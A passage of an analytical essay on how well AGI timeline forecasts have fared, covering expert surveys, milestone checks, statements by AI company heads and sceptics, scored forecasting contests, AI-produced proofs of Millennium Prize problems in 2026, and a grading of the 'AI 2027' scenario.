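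All three rounds use a harder target than Müller and Bostrom's. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The later rounds add "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts even if nobody uses it.

| Survey | Answered (response rate) | 10% chance of all tasks | Even chance of all tasks | Even chance of all occupations |
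|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | 2022* | 2040* | not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

\* For most professions, at the level of a typical human.

Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's points and then average the curves. The year in the table is where the average curve crosses 50%, so it doesn't mean that half the respondents chose an earlier date. Respondents also disagree enormously, which the average doesn't show. A larger sample makes the average more precise, but Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents of 2023 did not agree with each other any more than those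 of 2022.

AI Impacts told invitees only that the survey concerned the future of AI progress, and in 2023 it paid each participant $50 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Both measures should have kept enthusiasts from dominating the sample. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. That is reassuring about bias but less so about quality, because most of these dates came from people who had not studied the question and were answering a survey that took about 16 minutes.

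Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among the people who didn't answer, and people with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part. Most of the people with access to unreleased models work in industry, so the surveys probably underrepresent them.

#### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The change in the list of conferences cannot explain the larger shift, because authors from the original two conferences gave almost the same date as the rest.

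The obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. The researchers did change their minds, but it is harder to say whether they did so by the right amount. They also gave dates for smaller tasks, and the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by only one year on average. Eleven moved later. Most of those tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but the shift was also smaller in proportion. Thirteen years is about a third of the remaining wait, and one year is much less than a third of ten. The researchers seem to have changed their minds more about the long-term goal than about the smaller tasks leading to it.

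The thirteen-year shift does count against the idea that the expected wait always stays the same. It fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The last figure is within Armstrong and Sotala's old range of 15 to 25 years, so a sceptic could say that survey respondents have only now come to expect the same wait as people who make public predictions.

In early 2026, RAND's review still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one. The survey's estimate of 2047 therefore reflects opinions from three years ago, and researchers' estimates had shifted by thirteen years in the little more than a year before that survey.

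### All tasks or all occupations

The table's last column comes from an experiment inside the surveys. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents, chosen at random, when every *occupation*, rather than every task, would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Like the question about tasks, this one asked about feasibility, not adoption.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The dates that researchers forecast for the two should therefore be about the same, but they were 77 years apart in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

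In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then to leave it unused for several generations. Probably none of them do, because nobody answered both questions. The two groups were random samples of the same population, so a researcher who said 2047 might well have said 2116 if given the other question.

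Grace and colleagues say they don't know why people gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People in the occupations group first had to estimate when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher) would be automated, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to go. People who have just thought of such a job will probably give a later date for the automation of all jobs.

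The 2016 answers support this explanation. Respondents put the automation of their own job, AI researcher, between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. The other group, asked about tasks, expected machines to do *every* task in 45 years. So the gap doesn't depend on the word "all", since it appears even for a single job that the respondents know well. When they imagined a particular person's work, they saw obstacles that they missed or ignored when they thought about tasks in general. The answers don't show which group was closer to the truth, because people may also overrate the difficulty of their own work.

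Another possible explanation for the gap is that researchers hurrying through the survey may have misread the questions, as RAND's professional reviewers did. RAND's review says that full automation of labour requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the question explicitly excludes deployment. It also describes the all-tasks question using Müller and Bostrom's easier wording, which covers only most professions and a typical human. Both mistakes make the gap look more reasonable than it is.

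#### Other ways to move the answer

A second experiment varies the form of the question. Half of the respondents name the year in which the chance that the machine will exist reaches 50%, and the other half give the chance that it will exist in 10, 20 or 40 years. Both kinds of answer describe the same probability curve, but in 2023 the average wait was 17 years among people who named years and 34 among people who gave chances. The published date of 2047 therefore combines two estimates, 2040 and 2057.

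Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied. In 2016, those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected this to take 74. Neither citation counts nor years in the field made a clear difference. If better knowledge explained the differences in forecasts, one would expect experience to matter more than where someone went to university.

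The choice of question can move the date by 17 years, or by 69, so the surveys' dates are close to worthless as estimates of when AGI will arrive. But each round asks the same questions in the same ways, so the surveys can still show changes in researchers' expectations. Both main dates moved sharply earlier in 2023. RAND's review similarly rates the robustness of specific dates as "low" and that of the general movement towards earlier dates as "high".

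The second rating is a little generous. RAND treats surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power as independent methods that all point the same way. But the people making these forecasts read each other's work and react to the same new AI models, and the review warns elsewhere that forecasters in the same social networks can make the same mistakes.

### Checking the milestones

The surveys' smaller questions are more useful for testing the researchers, because many of the answers are now in. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked about 32 milestones. Here are eight whose outcome can be judged at least roughly:

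| Milestone | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | 2022 | Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations since 2024, but not clearly at that speed |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but it did not play from video or reliably beat the very best |
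| Write simple, readable Python code | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on the 57 standard games in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In November 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper; the best human had scored 90 |
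| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | AI proved several famous conjectures in 2026; people had posed them |

Five of the eight clearly came before the even-chance date. Poker was early by only a few months, the code and the essay by about three years, Atari by five and the Putnam by more than twenty. Laundry is late. Whether StarCraft was early depends on how strictly one reads the question. DeepMind moved on to other work after 2019, so nobody knows whether a serious attempt would have met every condition.

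If the researchers were well calibrated, about half of all milestones should arrive before their even-chance date. These eight cannot be used to check that, because they are not a random sample. They are also not independent of each other. Large language models improved AI's performance in code, essays and mathematics, so a researcher who failed to foresee those models would have predicted dates that were too late in all these areas, as the vaccine experts did for their three milestones in 2020.

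The 2023 survey defines a task as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so a task can be feasible before anyone does it. Laundry might already be feasible by that standard, which would make the forecast less wrong than it seems. The same definition makes forecasts that were too late look worse. The Putnam competition, for example, must have become feasible no later than 2025, and perhaps earlier.

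The order of the forecasts is the most revealing part, because it doesn't depend on how fast the whole field moved. In 2016, researchers thought that AI would take less than six years to manage laundry and 34 years to manage the Putnam mathematics competition, about as long as to write a best-selling novel. AI managed the Putnam first, so the researchers had misjudged which human abilities are hard for a machine.

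They had corrected part of this by 2023, when they gave the Putnam an even chance within ten years. But they gave less than even odds that AI would, within ten years and without further human help, solve a famous open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. According to RAND's review, a quarter of them put the chance at about 81%, and another quarter at only 30%.

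OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the proof may not meet the 2023 survey's condition about human help. Even so, a forecaster who had given AI a 30% chance of this by 2040 would have been badly surprised.

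The 2047 forecast is not necessarily much too late as well, because the question was about every task. The date on which machines can do everything depends on whichever task they learn last, which could easily be something like laundry or wiring a house. Researchers could therefore be decades too pessimistic about mathematics and still be too optimistic about that last task.

### What insiders and sceptics say now

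The heads of AI companies give much earlier dates than the surveys, but they are not all predicting the same thing.

*'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 report in The Free Press Journal, says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. He has suggested testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

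Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, sets a lower bar for AGI. His "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, so it needn't rival Einstein. He provisionally gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives ‘Minimal AGI’ before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). The two founders' forecasts are compatible, since Legg's lower bar would be met first. Legg's forecast is easier to score because it has a probability and a deadline 13 months away.

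In 2011, Legg already gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2028. He has kept that date, whereas most long-range forecasters, like the fusion planners, push their dates back as those dates get closer. His consistency is impressive if he meant Minimal AGI in 2011, but less so if the definition has become easier to meet since.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. Elon Musk made a bolder forecast in November 2023, when he said that AI would surpass the smartest human in three years. That deadline has just passed. AI has now proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but Musk did not say how he would measure the smartest human, so his supporters and critics can still disagree about whether he was right.

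Sceptics give later dates, though not as late as one might expect:

| Who and when | What they are predicting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | Nobel-level work in several fields | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | An agent with typical human cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, late 2025 | AGI | About 2030, moved back from 2027 |
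| Yann LeCun, October 2024 | Human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade", possibly much longer |
| Andrej Karpathy, 2025 | AGI | About a decade |
| Average survey respondent, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2047 |

LeCun argues that human-level AI needs a different design because language models lack an internal model of the physical world and cannot plan. Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks today's agents have too many shortcomings to fix quickly. Yet a decade from their statements is 2034 or 2035, more than ten years before the date forecast in the survey. The difference comes partly from the survey's demanding definition and partly from two years of further progress. A prominent researcher who says "a decade" now counts as a sceptic, but in 2006 the same answer would have put them among the most optimistic 5% of the voters at Dartmouth.

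Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, has been firmer. When Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus challenged him to a $100,000 bet. He doubts that the methods behind current models can reach general intelligence. Like LeCun's, his view is more about the methods than the date, so he could be right about current methods and still overestimate the wait if someone finds another method next year.

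### What insiders know and what they gain

People inside the companies use models that outsiders have not seen. They also know which training methods have worked and how much of their own research AI already does. The last of these matters a great deal for forecasts because AI that speeds up AI research could bring AGI much sooner. RAND's review notes that the companies hold the best evidence on AI's contribution to their research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, and that outsiders mostly hear the researchers' own accounts.

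Secrecy also limits what invited outsiders can publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers of the published version know more than the aviators of 1903, who had no one to tell them what the Wrights had measured, but they cannot check METR's numbers.

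Secrecy also hides bad news. A company has little reason to announce that an expensive training run gave disappointing results or that a promising method has stopped working. Outsiders who assume that all the secret evidence points to faster progress may be wrong, as the Americans were about German physicists in 1942.

The companies also gain from short forecasts, because predicting AGI within three years attracts investors and recruits and gets politicians' attention. RAND's review notes that the firms that spend most on AI also make the boldest predictions, so it is circular for observers to treat the spending as independent evidence that the predictions are sound. The review adds that a firm might spend heavily without expecting AGI soon, because it could not risk letting a rival get there first.

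The definition of AGI can have financial consequences. Under an agreement from October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and the two companies arranged for an independent panel to verify any announcement that it had.

None of this shows that the insiders are insincere. Geoffrey Hinton shortened his forecast and then left Google. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and his dates remained among the shortest of anyone's until late 2025, when he moved them back by three years, which someone trying to sell AI would be unlikely to do. Sceptics have interests too, since LeCun has his own design for AI to promote. But even sincere forecasts can be biased by who chooses to work at these companies. People who expect AGI soon are the most likely to join a company trying to build it, so its staff would have short timelines even if they had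 learned nothing at work. Spending every day among people who agree with them would also be unlikely to make them more cautious.

Insiders' statements deserve the most weight on subjects where they have the most private knowledge. Someone who has tested an unreleased model can say with authority what the public will be able to do with it in six months. The same person's date for AGI depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and on tasks, like laundry, that the unreleased model may not help with. RAND says the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration", so no company head has a record of predicting AGI that would justify trusting their date.

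That may begin to change within months. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering, and would work on its own for days or weeks. By December 2026 there was a strong case that AI had met this standard in mathematics. Anthropic did not say how the other disciplines would be tested or who would judge them.

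## Forecasting contests with scored questions about AI

The researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' surveys gained nothing by being right, and mostly gave dates that nobody can check yet. Forecasting contests use narrower questions. The organisers fix the wording and resolution criteria in advance, contestants give probabilities, and a formula later scores each probability against the outcome.

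The formula has to reward honesty. Suppose a contestant believes that an event has a 30% chance. Under the Brier score, saying so brings an expected penalty of

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

If a contestant believes the chance is 30%, saying 0% would raise the expected penalty to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, so contestants do best by stating what they believe. A company head talking to investors does not have this incentive.

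### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. It concerned four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

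| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Forecasters also gave a range of possible scores, and the results for MATH and MMLU were at the upper edge of those ranges. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly bold, and it did so three years early.

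Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters should still have allowed for a sudden jump on a benchmark that few people had yet worked on, but the timing is a good reason not to judge anyone by a single deadline.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range contestants could enter. Eli Lifland, a contestant, thought this might explain the miss on MMLU, but he called his own MATH forecast "quite poor" and doubted that a wider range would have fixed it. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety did not face the limit on ranges, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50.3% by 2026.

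In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. By then a version of GPT-4 had scored 69.6% on MATH, slightly below his middle estimate, and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, somewhat above his middle estimate for that test. Steinhardt (2023) judged in *AI forecasting two years in* that the users of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had done about as well as he had. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated the MMLU score. Their middle estimate for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

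He was marking his own work here, on only two questions. In the discussion of his results, one participant said he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Another reader wanted people with inside knowledge to take part, since their forecasts would be better, but a third replied that they had promised to keep what they knew secret. If insiders keep such promises, a public contest mostly measures how well outsiders can judge.

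### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on earlier scored questions. They made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. Most of the 172 questions concern later dates, but 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions. Since all four outcomes occurred, each Brier score in the table is (1 − p)²:

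| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

The benchmark percentages are best read as the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, a threshold nobody chose in advance. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the real score is equally likely to fall at any percentile of their stated distribution. The chance they gave to a score at least that high therefore averages 50%, and their Brier score averages about 0.33. That is a fairer standard than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by always saying 50%. Both groups did much worse than 0.33,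 and the superforecasters did worse than the other group.

Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were the more optimistic group in both subjects, as Tichy's Austrian specialists were, so their better scores on AI may owe as much to optimism as to knowledge.

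Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well on rare events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions concerned. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend. Participants who did well on these questions held much the same range of views about catastrophe by 2100 as those who did badly, so the scores are little help in deciding whom to believe about the long run.

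### Odds on an Olympiad gold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had already disagreed publicly about the tournament's question on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets six hard problems for the world's best school students. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, and while arguing in late 2021 they looked for an event on which their odds differed. Christiano (2022) recorded those odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

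Christiano and Yudkowsky scored their bet in bits, using the ratio between their probabilities. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because the less likely outcome would reveal more about whose view of AI was better. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so observers might reasonably learn little from either result.

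He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. This meant problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it meant problem 3, because some algebra problems are easier for machines than for people. In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard and solved problem 6, which almost no students had solved. The result did not count, because problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3, which the system failed to solve, was combinatorics. The system also took up to three days on some problems.

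In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-level result, with five of six problems solved. Some readers of the original post debated whether this met every term of the bet, but Yudkowsky's forecast had clearly been closer. He had still put the odds at about five to one against. One reader had guessed in 2022 that most people in deep learning would put the chance above 16%. The tournament's experts, asked a few months later, put it at about 8%.

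### Better forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast the coming year, and 421 did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
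| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% within weeks | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming faults) | 55%, then 71.7% within weeks | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

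The benchmark forecasts were far better than those of 2021, but they came from different people, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had learned from the earlier misses. Most participants had heard about the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their enthusiasm may explain part of the improvement, because progress was rapid that year, but it can't explain all of it. Participants who expected machines to reach that point after 2030 did at least as well as the others on the one-year questions.

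The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which was months out of date. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far short of what the companies reached.

### The expert panel

*Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned every month since June 2025. The panel consists of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the Institute can see who changes their mind, which was not possible with the surveys of AI researchers.

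Even careful organisers can misread their own question, as the Institute did in the first round of its LEAP survey. It described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI would compress years of research into days, and asked experts what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal (2025) explained that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario, just as a pollster can predict a 55% share of the vote for a candidate who is almost sure to win. The Institute corrected its report.

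The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a round from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the first round. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts in 2022, but they now gave slightly earlier dates for AGI. Assuming it arrives this century, their median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

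The panel also predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI would complete in 80% of attempts by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by the end of the year.

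### The Millennium Prize problems

Mathematics in 2026 provided a new test of forecasts, because many people had recently made numerical predictions about it. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven famous problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and by 2024 people had solved one. The forecast on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, which a user called isinlor posted in 2020 as *Next millenium prize problem solved by AI*, was 40% in December 2024 and 38% about a year later.

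That question has no early deadline, so it reveals little about how near people thought a solution was. Other forecasters had to consider dates:

- Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a solution by an AI working independently, published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 its users gave this a 39% chance before 2030. By August 2025 they gave it 27%, and Metaculus still showed about the same in June 2026, with a median date of December 2035.
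- On Manifold, a market where people bet play money, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 31% to the years 2025 to 2029.
- The expert panel gave a median of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 for AI solving a problem or substantially helping to.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that a computer had checked the proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of code. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved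 math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

Most forecasters had therefore put the chance of even one such solution before 2030 below 50%, and AI produced two within eleven weeks in 2026. The date forecast on Metaculus had moved later during 2025, further from the actual date, and it was still too late after the Olympiad gold. Only 14 to 18 people answered, though, so a few newcomers could have caused the shift. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters still expected the hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035 a week before it was proved, and more than two months after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved. He also pointed out that until then a sceptic could have said that AI was solving whichever famous problems suited it. The Riemann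 hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson fared better because he declined to forecast. At dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

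One of the best forecasts came from an insider, Demis Hassabis, who said at the beginning of 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Press reports later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. A rival company produced the solution about twenty months after his remark. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that deciding whether to take Hassabis seriously was the biggest factor in his estimate of 40% by 2030, twice the panel's median.

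#### Solved, but not yet officially

Nobody has collected a Millennium Prize, and Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to seek one. The panel's question depends on the Clay Institute's decision, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland took the wait into account and gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025.

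Mayland's 2% will score better than the panel's 10% when that part of the question resolves as "no", even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. The Brier scores will be 0.0004 and 0.01 under the official criteria, but would have been 0.96 and 0.81 if the question had been about the proof itself. He read the rules better than most of the panel, a forecasting skill that is unrelated to judging how near a breakthrough is. The 2030 deadline could have the same problem, since the Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution.

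Wording and layout also affected the probabilities. A second Manifold market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, has almost the same title as the first, but its traders gave 2025–2029 a 55% chance, compared with 31% in the first market. The first market divided the years up to 2050 into five-year periods, while the second offered 2025–2029 and then much longer periods. People tend to spread their probabilities over the options they are given, so the first market's extra options for later years probably drew bets away from 2025–2029.

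### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Driverless cars are the best-known case of excessive optimism about AI. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024 driverless cars made only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips.

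The expert panel's median forecast is 7.3% of trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030. The share would have to triple every year to reach the 2027 figure, but could then grow much more slowly and still reach the 2030 figure. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He expected city-by-city regulation and the work of building the cars to slow the spread of a technology that already worked. Neither forecast can be scored yet.

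Most forecasts of AI's economic effects cannot be scored yet either. The panel's median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. Musk chose an earlier deadline, saying in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. At the end of that year, the best system still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld.

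#### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon exceeds all human abilities. Its notes forecast that in mid-2025 AI systems would score 85% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and 65% on OSWorld. According to Epoch AI, the top SWE-bench Verified score was still 80.9% at the end of the year. The top OSWorld score passed 65% in the last months of 2025.

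The forecasters who wrote the scenario graded its first year in early 2026. They concluded that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the events described were roughly on schedule. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. This is a small error for such a bold scenario. But the early part of the scenario mostly extended existing trends, so the grades are weak evidence about the later part, in which AI speeds up its own development.

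The pace may also have changed since. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reports that their mid-January prediction for the year about the length of software tasks already looked too cautious by early March. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before also suggests a faster pace. *AI 2027* cannot receive a Brier score, because it is a story without probabilities for its events, and its authors considered later dates quite possible.

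### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its abilities, especially in mathematics, although SWE-bench and robustness to altered pictures are exceptions. The clearest errors about AI's spread through the physical world are overestimates, but those come from company heads making promises, whereas the errors about tests come from contestants trying to win. The revenue of AI companies does not fit the pattern, since even enthusiasts underestimated it.

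Forecasts of benchmark scores tend to be too low partly because a record score cannot fall. Someone who forecast 12.7% on MATH when the record was 6.9% could be too high by at most 5.8 points, but too low by as many as 87. The large misses that people remember will therefore nearly always be underestimates, even if forecasters overestimate just as often.

Forecasters only partly corrected themselves after the early misses. One participant in the Persuasion Tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning against underestimating progress, but the tournament's forecasts for the MATH benchmark were still too low. By 2025 a different group could predict benchmark scores a year ahead fairly well. Forecasters did not improve in the same way at judging achievements with no score to extrapolate, such as a proof of a famous conjecture.

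These contests also contain fewer separate surprises than they seem to. The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes in the tournament chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

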